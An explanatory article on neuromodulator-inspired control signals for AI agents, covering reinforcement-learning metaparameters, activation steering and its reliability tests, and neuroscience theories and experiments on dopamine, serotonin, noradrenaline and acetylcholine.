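# Neuromodulator-style control signals for steering the dispositions of AI agents

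## What is a neuromodulator-style control signal for an AI agent?

A neuromodulator-style control signal is a number, or a small set of numbers, that acts across a whole AI agent and shifts its general behavior, such as how much risk it takes, how long it waits for a reward, and how readily it tries something new. It does not specify any particular action. The idea comes from neuroscience. A few chemicals that spread through much of the brain seem to shift animals' behavior in a similar way. Engineers have since built several quite different mechanisms that fit this description.

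*Mood Manifolds* (Fumarola and Ruan) illustrates the use of such a signal with a household robot that should move fast through an empty room and slowly near a child. The physics is the same in both situations, but the robot should weigh the time it saves against the risk of a collision differently. An engineer could retrain the robot to be careful, or train two versions and swap between them, but both options are awkward if the child walks in halfway through the job. It would be easier to raise a single signal for caution and leave everything the robot has learned unchanged.

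### The chemicals behind the name

A neuron usually signals to its neighbour by releasing a neurotransmitter across the synapse, the narrow gap between them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline reach much further. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025), a review of their roles in learning, describes how small clusters of cells make them (the raphe nuclei for serotonin, the locus coeruleus for noradrenaline) and send fibres to the cortex, the thalamus, the hippocampus and elsewhere. There the chemicals change how excitable neurons are and how easily the connections between them strengthen or weaken, over anything from milliseconds to hours. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026) notes that such chemicals alter what other signals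 do without carrying explicit content of their own. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that different neuromodulators control different settings of a learning algorithm. The 2025 review warns against matching each neuromodulator to a single function, since a single task tends to involve several of them and they affect one another's release.

A control signal shifts a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows across many situations. "Be 20% more cautious" is closer to a control signal than "Stop at the kitchen door," which is a command. A robot has a cautious disposition if it keeps its distance from children, dogs, stairs and hot stoves, while braking for one child in one hallway is a reaction.

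### What an agent computes

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the results, and use the feedback to adapt. Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematics for this. At each step the agent is in a state s (child two metres ahead, hallway otherwise clear), takes an action a (keep going, slow down) and receives a reward r, a number that can be negative. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. Often the agent can access only part of the state, called its observation o.

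Many agents learn by estimating values. The value V(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. A low γ makes the agent impatient, because delayed rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size, while with γ at 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths.

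After each step the agent compares its estimate with what happened. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) describes the gap, the temporal-difference error δ, as a measure of surprise. With discounting it is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(s, a)

and the agent shifts its old estimate by a fraction η of that error, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the robot values "keep going" at 5, then receives a reward of 2 and finds itself in a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9 the error is 2 + 0.9 − 5 = −2.1, and with η = 0.1 the estimate drops from 5 to 4.79. Numbers like γ and η are metaparameters: they govern how the agent learns or chooses.

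Van Duijn and colleagues divide a language model agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and runs the loop. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The current state of the list is called the residual stream, h, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Each layer computes an update from h and adds it to h. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The text so far serves as the observation, and the tokens the model generates specify the action. Because each layer changes the residual stream by adding to it, an engineer can add something there too.

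### Four places to put the number

The table compares four levers by where they act and whether they work on frozen weights, which are a network's parameters after training has stopped.

| Lever | Formula | What the number changes | Effect on frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning multiplier | V ← V + ηMδ | Size of each learning step | None |
| Control input | π(a ∣ o, m) | An input to the policy | Yes, if the policy learned to use m |
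| Temperature | softmax(z/T) | Randomness of the choice | Yes |
| Activation steering | h′ = h + αv | Activations inside the network | Yes |

**Learning multiplier.** Li and colleagues write the change in a biological connection as a term that depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins, multiplied by a modulator M that many connections share. In the robot's case, M = 3 would triple the effect of one bad surprise, taking the estimate from 5 to 4.37 instead of 4.79. The multiplier changes the agent's behaviour only through what the agent goes on to learn. Fumarola and Ruan prove that if a trained agent runs the policy π(a ∣ o), changing a number that appeared only in the training objective has no effect, because the action probabilities depend only on the observation and the fixed parameters. People do mistake a training coefficient for a setting they can adjust in the finished agent.

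A **control input** is a signal m that the policy receives alongside the observation throughout training. The training objective changes with m, so the network can learn how to behave at each value. Fumarola and Ruan use three numbers, for reward, hazard cost and randomness, which set a scale and a shift inside the network's layers. The drawback is that someone has to decide before training which dispositions m should control.

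**Temperature.** Softmax turns scores z into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Dividing the scores by a temperature T first controls how random the choice is. For three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top option's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2, where the worst option's probability is 19%. The order of preference never changes. A high temperature therefore produces random exploration, in which the agent tries things by chance. Directed exploration, in which the agent picks an option because it knows little about it, requires a measure of what the agent does not know, which T does not provide.

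In **activation steering**, the engineer adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a steering strength α, to the residual stream while the model runs. This requires finding v but not training the model.

### How to find a steering vector

Imagine a model whose residual stream holds only two numbers. Give it three questions that offer a small sum now or a larger one later, and append to each question first the patient answer, then the impatient one. Record h at the answer each time:

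| Question | h with patient answer | h with impatient answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |

The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). Suppose a new prompt puts the model at h = (2, 2). With α = 1, the steered activation is (5, 3), well on the patient side. With α = 0.5 it is (3.5, 2.5), and with α = −1 it is (−1, 1), which should make the model more impatient. With α = 0 the activation is unchanged, which gives experimenters a convenient control.

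Real models have thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers, and the recipe doesn't specify which layer to steer or how strongly. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors from 300 multiple-choice examples for each of five behaviours, one of them a preference for immediate reward. A full search for the best setting took 110 steered runs per behaviour and model, one for each combination of 22 layers and five strengths. Free text has no single answer letter at which to record h, so they tried the average over the response, its last token, and the last token before the response begins.

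Studies also differ in how widely they apply the signal. Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice test adds the vector at one token, just before the answer letter. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a set-up closer to a broadcast, which scales v to length 1 and then adds αv at every token position in one layer throughout generation. The toy vector above has a length of about 3.2, so an α of 5 adds a vector of length 5 with this scaling and about 16 without it. Strengths from different studies are comparable only if the units match.

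### Who turns the dial, and where the analogy gives out

Meta-learning is often discussed alongside these four levers, but it differs in kind from them. An inner loop learns a task, and an outer loop uses many tasks to improve how the inner loop learns. The outer loop can set η, T or m in place of a human. It can also produce a network that adapts on its own, with no separate setting to adjust.

The comparison with the brain is limited, particularly for activation steering, because neuromodulators largely change how strongly neurons respond, while a steering vector adds a fixed offset. In *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing*, Mishra, Kheradpezhouh and Arabzadeh (2024) vibrated the whiskers of anaesthetised mice at five amplitudes, including zero, and recorded 23 neurons with and without a drug that boosts one type of acetylcholine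 receptor. For each neuron, they plotted the response with the drug against the response without it and fitted a line. A slope above 1 means the drug multiplies the response, and a raised intercept means it adds a constant. The mean slope was 2.05, and 91% of the neurons had a slope above 1, while the intercepts showed no systematic change, so strong responses grew more than weak ones.

A steering vector adds the same αv to h whether or not the prompt is about waiting, though later layers may turn that constant addition into different effects for different prompts. Temperature is closer to the biology in this respect, because dividing every logit by T changes the gain. A control input that sets both a scale and a shift can change the gain or add an offset. The biological evidence comes from one receptor in one patch of mouse cortex, so it is weak evidence about neuromodulators in general.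 A second drug that activates the same receptor also raised the neurons' baseline firing, so gain and offset do not separate perfectly in the brain either.

### Five tests

Many interventions change an agent's behavior without giving usable, graded control over its caution or patience. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a criticism that evaluations of steering tend to lack consistency, magnitude and specificity. For agents, it makes sense to require five things of a control signal: its effect should have the intended sign, grow predictably with the signal, be specific to the intended disposition, and transfer to new contexts, and the agent should remain competent.

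Choosing the sign of a steering vector does not guarantee the direction of its effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. All seven methods they used to build the vector moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the vector pushed the wrong way on about a third of individual samples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked better where the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, as the three pairs in the toy example roughly do. A vector that works on average could still push the robot the wrong way when it is dealing with the child.

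The effect of steering does not always grow predictably with its strength, α. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a useful middle range of strengths. Researchers who test only one strength cannot tell where it falls in that range.

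One of two checks for specificity is whether any vector of the same size would have had the same effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports such a comparison for vectors meant to make a model do a given word task. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four others of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, which would have looked like a success if three comparison vectors had not scored between 0.612 and 0.665.

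The other check is whether unrelated behaviour changes too. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. When a prompt then asked only for the duck style, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of responses, compared with none for a model that had not trained on the documents. Activation steering towards the style could also have this effect. A vector for patience might likewise change a behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

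Transfer is the hardest test for steering in agents, because researchers usually calibrate steering on short questions. Hundia and colleagues found that a method for predicting which individual examples would respond to steering worked for some behaviours in multiple choice but became inconsistent in free text. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared how the effect of steering changes with its strength in chat and in tool-using agent loops. Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum effect in the agent loop at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more strength in the agent loop than in chat. In all five cases where Pinto could compute the ratio of the two effects, the steering vector looked more effective in the agent than in chat at one strength and less effective at another.

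Competence comes last because an agent that loses it can still appear to pass the other tests. A robot that never moves, for example, would pass a test of whether it is safe around children. In one of Pinto's agent runs, with the model OLMo 2 7B, the measured response reached 0.995 at strength 30 and dropped to −0.005 at strength 43, when the output was no longer coherent. A curve fitted through those points gave the largest positive shift between chat and agent in the study, but Pinto discarded it.

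## Which settings of a learning agent have neuromodulators been said to control?

Anyone who trains a reinforcement learning agent has to choose its learning rate and other metaparameters, usually by trial and error, and values that suit one task often fail on another. Animals adapt to new surroundings without outside tuning. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, took this as a sign that the brain adjusts its own metaparameters. The neuromodulators seemed good candidates for doing this because of their wide reach. Doya developed the idea in a longer paper in 2002. His laboratory's page, OIST's *Systems Neurobiology Group*, summarizes that paper in four hypotheses: dopamine signals the reward prediction error, serotonin controls the time scale over which the animal predicts reward, noradrenaline controls how widely it explores, and acetylcholine controls how fast it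 updates its memory.

Each chemical has a definite place in the algorithm. The prediction error for taking action a in state s is

δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state the action leads to. This is the error from the robot example, except that V now belongs to a state and not to an action. Dopamine carries δ, and serotonin sets the discount factor γ inside it. The agent then chooses by the softmax rule

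P(a) = exp[βδ(s, a)] / Σ exp[βδ(s, a′)]

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The inverse temperature β, which Doya gives to noradrenaline, is just 1/T, so a high β makes choice less random. V(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels out here, and the agent in effect compares r + γV(s′) across actions. Finally the agent learns:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ(s, a)

and acetylcholine sets the learning rate η.

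### Patience, randomness and memory in numbers

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 20 now or 100 after 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, so the agent takes the 20. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 82, so the agent waits. The agent's choice switches at a γ of about 0.92. Raising γ also pushes every other choice between sooner and later rewards toward the later one, so γ is a plausible setting for patience in general.

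A very high γ can slow learning. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, part of Doya's online textbook, points out that values grow very large as γ approaches 1. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 10 in total at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. The prediction error then consists mostly of differences between large estimates, and the reward itself contributes little. The chapter's rule of thumb for a goal n steps away is γ = 1 − 1/n. For 20 steps that gives 0.95, at which a reward of 100 that is 20 steps away is worth about 36.

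Raising γ in an agent that has already learned may not make it patient right away, because it learned its stored values, V(s′), under the old γ. If it trained at 0.9, the state one step into the wait has a stored value of about 13.5. Raising γ to 0.99 at the moment of choice makes waiting worth 0.99 × 13.5, or about 13.4, which is still less than 20. The agent becomes patient only after it relearns its values, unless it plans by simulating the future and can apply the new γ to the whole sequence at once.

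Noradrenaline's setting, β, affects the agent's choices immediately. If two options have values 1.0 and 0.5, the agent chooses the better one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 10. At β = 0, it ignores what it has learned and chooses at random.

Acetylcholine has been said to control the learning rate, η. According to the OIST chapter, η should be about 1/N to average over the last N experiences. An agent with η = 0.1 in effect remembers about ten outcomes, and one with η = 0.01 remembers about a hundred. The first agent adapts faster when the world changes, but is more easily misled by a run of bad luck.

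### Dopamine teaches, and nothing here sets risk

Dopamine differs from the other three neuromodulators because the prediction error δ is a teaching signal, not a setting. The forum post *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)* points out that a prediction error can be positive or negative relative to a baseline, while a learning rate should never go below zero.

If a drug that raised dopamine added the same constant to δ for every action, the constant would cancel out of the softmax and the next choice would not change. The drug would distort learning instead. For example, adding 3 to the household robot's error of −2.1 would raise its estimate for "keep going" from 5 to 5.09 instead of lowering it, so the robot would learn to favor an action that had just turned out badly. After enough of these updates, the robot might look bold even though its attitude to risk had not changed.

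Where would such an attitude sit? Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, writes the value of a reward as

V = f(amount) × g(delay) × h(probability)

and puts risk in the curvature of f or h. Compare a sure 5 with an even chance of 10. If value is proportional to amount, the two are equal. If it saturates, as in f = r/(r + Q), the sure thing wins: with Q = 10 it is worth 0.33, against 0.25 for the gamble. With Q = 100 the gap almost disappears. A function with a high threshold does the reverse, which is how Doya explains a poor person who buys lottery tickets because no smaller sum would buy a house. Q would make a perfectly good risk dial, but the four hypotheses do not give it a chemical.

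Randomness should not be treated as a measure of risk-taking, because making choices more random by lowering β can make an agent gamble more or less, depending on which option it values more. If a gamble is worth 0.5 and the safe option 1.0, lowering β from 10 to 1 raises the rate of gambling from 1% to 38%. If the values are swapped, the same change lowers the rate from 99% to 62%.

Doya's 2008 review links noradrenaline to risk-taking and dopamine to willingness to make an effort, but calls the experimental reports "rather equivocal". Its table of findings on delayed reward includes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, so even patience is not linked to just one chemical.

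### Reward and punishment as opponents

Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) proposed a rival account in the same journal issue as Doya's. Their paper, *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, started from the observation that the two chemicals often have opposite effects, with dopamine promoting approach and serotonin promoting withdrawal or restraint. They also separated phasic activity (brief bursts and pauses) from tonic activity (the slowly changing background level), which Doya's equations do not distinguish.

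Their model drops the discount factor. The agent compares each reward with the average reward per step, r̄:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Phasic dopamine still carries the fast part of the error. Tonic serotonin represents the average reward r̄, which the agent subtracts from each reward. Suppose a hungry person receives unpredictable bits of breakfast cereal, worth 1 per step on average, and updates r̄ by a tenth of the difference each step. At the start r̄ is 0, so the average error is 1 and the person enjoys the cereal. After ten steps r̄ is about 0.65, so the same cereal gives an average error of only 0.35. If the supply then stops, the error falls to −0.65 and slowly returns to zero. Daw and colleagues used this to explain an old psychological finding, that people get used to a steady pleasure and feel bad when it ends.

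They mirrored the arrangement for punishment. Tonic dopamine signals the average punishment, which the agent adds back, so that a shock during a long run of shocks is less surprising. They gave dopamine this role, which seems backwards for a reward chemical, to account for measurements in which dopamine rose during prolonged footshock. Finally, they speculated that phasic serotonin carries a prediction error for punishment, but acknowledged that there was little evidence of such a signal.

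Earlier researchers had proposed that the balance of dopamine and serotonin in part of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, decides between approach and withdrawal. Daw and colleagues cite this account of caution as a motivation for their theory, but leave such automatic effects out of the model. Cools (2010), in *Serotonin and dopamine unifying affective activational and decision functions*, later tried to derive time discounting and risk sensitivity from the same opponent mechanism. The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* offers some support for the opponency itself, describing mice that learned faster when experimenters boosted dopamine and reduced serotonin together. But Daw and colleagues already knew of experiments in which raising serotonin also raised dopamine.

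### Acting faster when time is valuable

Two of the same researchers then proposed that dopamine signals average reward. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) wanted to explain how hard an animal works, which most reinforcement learning models leave out. Dopamine drugs have large effects on the speed of behaviour, and some of those effects appear too soon for learning to explain them.

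Their simulated rat, in a box with a lever and a food tray, chooses both an action and the time τ it will take. Acting quickly costs energy, which they model as C/τ. Acting slowly costs time, during which the rat could have been earning its average reward R̄, so the opportunity cost is R̄τ. If nothing else depends on speed, the total C/τ + R̄τ is lowest at

τ = √(C/R̄)

With C = 4 and R̄ = 1, the best time is 2 seconds. If R̄ rises to 4, the best time falls to 1 second. The opportunity cost is the same whatever the rat is doing. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so it should press the lever faster and also groom faster to get back to the lever. Niv and colleagues propose that tonic dopamine carries R̄.

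Of all these proposals, this may be the closest to the control signal an engineer would want, because changing one number immediately changes the pace of every action without retraining. When Niv and colleagues cut R̄ by 60% to imitate dopamine loss, their simulated rats made fewer lever presses in a 30-minute session, especially when each pellet required many presses. The rats slowed down on every schedule, but on easy schedules they spent most of the session eating, which the cut did not slow, so the number of presses barely fell. Real rats with dopamine damage show the same pattern, which can look like a special dislike of hard work even if they are slowing down on every schedule. The simulated rats also switched between activities less often, although no setting for exploration had changed.

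Niv and colleagues note that their proposal seems to reverse the 2002 one, in which tonic dopamine stood for punishment. They suggest a possible reconciliation: an animal that must act to escape a shock also suffers for every second it delays, so average punishment could also favour acting faster. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) challenges the reward version, having found in healthy people that manipulating dopamine affected vigour independently of opportunity cost.

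### Weighing benefits against costs

For risk, the most explicit proposal is a model called OpAL*, which Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, built on an earlier model named Opponent Actor Learning. It relies on the fact that dopamine has opposite effects on two populations of neurons in the striatum. One, with D1 receptors, learns a weight G for the benefits of each action. The other, with D2 receptors, learns a weight N for its costs. A good surprise strengthens G and weakens N, and a disappointment does the opposite. To choose, the agent combines them:

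Act(a) = β(1 + ρ)G(a) − β(1 − ρ)N(a)

and applies softmax to the result. Here ρ is the dopamine level at the moment of choice. Above zero it gives benefits more weight than costs, and below zero it gives costs more weight.

An agent might choose between a safe option with G = 1 and N = 0.5 and a risky one with G = 2 and N = 1.5. With β = 1 and ρ = 0, both score 0.5, so the agent picks each half the time. At ρ = 0.5, the safe option scores 1.25 and the risky one 2.25, so the agent picks the risky one 73% of the time. At ρ = −0.5, it picks the risky one 27% of the time. Changing β alone could not produce these shifts, because it doesn't break ties or change which option scores higher.

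Two sets of weights may serve a brain better than one net value because they specialize. Each update to G is proportional to G itself, and likewise for N, so the two diverge during learning. G becomes good at distinguishing between actions that are often rewarded, and N between actions that rarely are. Jaskir and Frank compare this to choosing a restaurant. When plenty of good places are open, a person chooses by the food, but if only fast food is available, they may choose by price and distance. OpAL* therefore raises ρ when rewards have been plentiful and lowers it when they have been scarce. In simulations, it also reproduced a finding that people gamble more on the same offer when it appears among richer ones.

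Jaskir and Frank tie dopamine to the general level of reward, much as Niv and colleagues do, but they argue that it affects risk-taking, whereas Niv and colleagues argue that it affects speed. Both could be true, in which case dopamine would be poorly suited to adjusting either one alone.

### Noradrenaline and the problem of dose

Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, which in humans has only about 16,000 such neurons on each side. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, proposed that it adjusts the gain of the circuits that receive it (norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline). They use a standard formula for a simple model neuron:

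activation = 1 / (1 + exp[−gain × input])

Raising the gain from 1 to 3 lifts activation from 0.73 to 0.95 for an input of 1 and lowers it from 0.27 to 0.05 for an input of −1, so the contrast between the two grows. Softmax with two options has the same form, with β as the gain and the difference in value as the input, so up to this point Aston-Jones and Cohen agree with Doya.

They differ on timing. In what Aston-Jones and Cohen call the phasic mode, the locus coeruleus fires a burst when the animal reaches a decision about its task. The burst raises gain at the right moment, and the animal performs well. In the tonic mode, background firing is high and the bursts are absent. The animal becomes distractible and looks for something else to do, which is useful if the current task has stopped yielding rewards. In their account, two regions of the frontal cortex that track costs and rewards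 control the switch between modes.

Focus therefore follows an inverted U as noradrenaline rises. With very little noradrenaline the animal is drowsy, with a moderate level and clear bursts it is focused, and with a high constant level it wanders. An experimenter who tests only one dose could find that noradrenaline either increases or reduces exploration, depending on the animal's starting level.

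### Reports of uncertainty

Another line of theory holds that the chemicals carry information about the world, which determines the right settings. *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (Dayan and Yu, 2002) and *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, a sign that the situation itself has changed. If a weather forecast is right 70% of the time, one wrong forecast is no surprise. But ten wrong forecasts in a row would happen about six times in a million if each were independent, so it makes more sense to suspect that something has changed, such as the forecaster using the wrong map.

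On this account, a surge of noradrenaline should make an animal give up its current assumptions. The animal may then explore more and learn faster, since both make sense after a real change. More acetylcholine should make the animal rely less on cues it already knows to be unreliable. It is less clear that the animal should also learn faster, because if a cue is noisy but stable, the animal should average over many outcomes, which by the 1/N rule requires a low learning rate.

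The forum post defends the learning-rate reading. It argues that an animal should remember as much as possible while fighting a lion, but that when it is sitting by a campfire, new memories are worth less than the old ones they might overwrite. The post also gives a reason to expect side effects: if evolution has one signal for "learn quickly now", other processes that are useful at the same moments, such as fast reactions, will probably come to depend on it too. Neither reading is well established. In *Acetylcholine in amygdala does not encode outcome uncertainty*, Dahan (2022) describes direct evidence for the uncertainty theory as scarce and adds a negative result.

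It matters for control whether a neuromodulator acts as a setting or carries information. *Neuromodulation*, a Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics page on Dayan's research, describes neuromodulators as representing prediction errors, average reward and forms of uncertainty. If that is right, artificially raising a neuromodulator is like giving the animal false information, and it should shift every behaviour that relies on that information.

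### What should happen if one chemical rises

| Chemical | What it carries, sets or reports | Prediction if it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | Little immediate change in choice; the agent comes to overvalue what it has just done |
| Dopamine | Average punishment | Outcomes seem better than expected |
| Dopamine | Average reward | All actions speed up at once |
| Dopamine | Weight on benefits over costs | More risk-taking at once |
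| Serotonin | Discount factor | More waiting, perhaps only after relearning |
| Serotonin | Average reward | Outcomes seem worse than expected |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | Less random choice |
| Noradrenaline | Gain, in two modes | Better focus, then distraction and search |
| Noradrenaline | Unexpected uncertainty | The agent drops its current assumptions sooner |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Faster learning and faster forgetting |
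| Acetylcholine | Expected uncertainty | Less reliance on familiar cues |

The proposals conflict most sharply over serotonin and patience. In the average-reward model, each step of waiting subtracts r̄ from a reward's value, so a reward of 100 after 20 steps is worth 100 − 20r̄. That is 40 at r̄ = 3, which beats a reward of 20 now, but 0 at r̄ = 5. If more serotonin means a higher r̄, the agent should wait less, whereas Doya's mapping has it wait more. Daw and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they associate serotonin with holding back from action, which an observer could easily mistake for patience. Doya's group at OIST has also revised its account. It found that the effect of stimulating serotonin neurons depends on how certain the reward is and how uncertain its timing is, and proposed in 2021 that serotonin may signal the availability of time and resources.

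The predictions for dopamine differ mainly in when the effects should appear, and Niv and colleagues suggest using this timing to tell them apart. In one well-known experiment, a rat can climb a barrier to reach four pellets or walk freely to one. Healthy hungry rats mostly climb, and rats that have lost dopamine mostly do not. Niv and colleagues argue that the loss weakens the teaching signal, so that four pellets register as perhaps two and one as a half. The advantage of climbing shrinks from 3 to 1.5, which may no longer justify the effort, but the rat needs a few trials to learn this. The loss of tonic dopamine, however, should slow the rat immediately. On the first trial, then, the rat should still choose the barrier but climb it slowly.

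## Does changing one neuromodulator change one disposition in animals and people?

Experimenters test these predictions by raising or blocking one neuromodulator and measuring what the animal or person does. The results fit poorly with any theory in which each neuromodulator controls its own disposition. Changing one neuromodulator often shifts the behaviour the theory predicts, but usually only in some tasks or some subjects, and it sometimes also shifts behaviour the experimenters weren't studying.

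### Serotonin and waiting mice

Doya's group at OIST has tested its hypothesis about serotonin and patience with optogenetics, a technique for switching neurons on or off with light. The researchers breed mice whose serotonin neurons make a light-sensitive protein, then run an optical fibre to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of these neurons with dense connections to the forebrain. A pulse of blue light switches the neurons on, and a pulse of yellow light ends the effect. The researchers use the blue light in a randomly chosen half of the trials, so they can compare each mouse's behaviour with and without it.

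Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, made hungry mice hold their noses in a hole until a food pellet dropped. On some trials no pellet came, and the researchers timed how long the mouse held on before it gave up. These are the averages for those trials:

| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay | Mice | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
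|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6 | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 75% | 2 | 3 s | 5 | 7.84 s | 8.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 3 s | 3 | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 50% | 3 | 3 s | 3 | 6.60 s | 6.85 s |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 6 | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6 | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 6 | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
| 75% | 1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 6 | 12.26 s | 14.48 s |
| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 6 | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |
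| 75% | 1 | 10 s | 4 | 17.55 s | 19.40 s |

When food was likely, stimulation added about a second to a seven-second wait. The light alone had no effect on five ordinary mice, which waited 7.36 seconds with blue light and 7.35 with yellow. When food was unlikely, the effect of stimulation disappeared. Three pellets at 25% are worth as much on average as one pellet at 75%, and the mice waited longer for three pellets than for one, but serotonin did not lengthen that wait further. The small increases at 50% were not significant, though with only three mice the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

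Serotonin stimulation prolonged waiting more when the timing of food was uncertain. It lengthened the wait by about 12% when food always came at 6 seconds and by 34% when food came at 2, 6 or 10 seconds, although the average delay was the same. The increase was only 11% when food always came at 10 seconds, so the length of the delay can't explain the difference.

A higher discount factor should make a delayed pellet more attractive at any probability. Miyazaki and colleagues concede that simple discounting has trouble with this pattern, and they propose that serotonin raises the mouse's confidence that food is coming at all. Let p be the mouse's initial estimate that this is a food trial, and S the chance that food, if it is coming, would still not have arrived. By Bayes' rule the mouse's estimate after waiting in vain is

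P(food trial) = pS / (pS + 1 − p)

Suppose the mouse gives up when the probability that food is still coming drops below 20%, and its expectation of when food will arrive follows a bell curve. If it starts with a probability of p = 0.75 that food will come at all, it gives up about 1.4 standard deviations after the average expected time. With p = 0.95, it gives up after about 2.2. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 therefore adds about 0.8 seconds of waiting if the standard deviation is 1 second, and 2.5 seconds if it is 3. This matches the experiment, in which the mice's extra wait was much longer when the timing of food was less certain.

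The model's account of reward probability is weaker because Miyazaki and colleagues built the result into the model. They chose a formula in which stimulation raises an estimated probability of 0.75 to 0.89 but raises one of 0.25 only to 0.30. They call several of their assumptions, including this one, arbitrary.

In *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*, Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) tested whether serotonin also keeps a mouse working. They trained mice to press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times for a pellet, and on some trials no number of presses earned one. Stimulating serotonin neurons in eight mice again prolonged waiting in the nose-poke task, but it did not change how long or how many times the same mice pressed the lever.

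This result is a problem for both of the group's explanations. If serotonin raised the discount factor, it should have helped the mice persist at the lever, since that pellet is also delayed. Under the confidence model, conditions were close to ideal for a large effect, because about 80% of the lever trials were rewarded and the mouse could not know how many presses each one needed.

Perhaps pressing a lever already activates the serotonin neurons so strongly that stimulation adds little. Taira and colleagues tested this by silencing the neurons instead. Five mice then gave up waiting sooner, but six others kept pressing the lever for as long as before.

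An older rival theory holds that serotonin suppresses action in general, which would help a mouse keep still. A finer statistical analysis found slightly fewer and slower presses under stimulation in the period before the mouse first broke off to look for food. But this effect was subtle, and the theory seems to predict a clear one. Serotonin neurons affect patience in mice, if patience means staying still for food the mouse is fairly sure of getting.

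### A drug that changed how learning adapts

Doya assigned the learning rate to acetylcholine, but a large experiment on people found that a drug acting on dopamine and noradrenaline also affected it. The drug, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), blocks the proteins that clear both chemicals away after release, so they act for longer. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019) gave 102 volunteers 20 mg on one day and a placebo on another. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

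The volunteers chose between a blue and a green box to win points. In stable phases the odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases they changed every 10 to 30 trials. A good learner should have a higher learning rate in volatile phases, because old results soon go out of date. Cook and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's choices to estimate the learning rate in each type of phase. On placebo, the rate was 0.33 in both. On the drug, it was 0.30 in stable phases and 0.35 in volatile ones.

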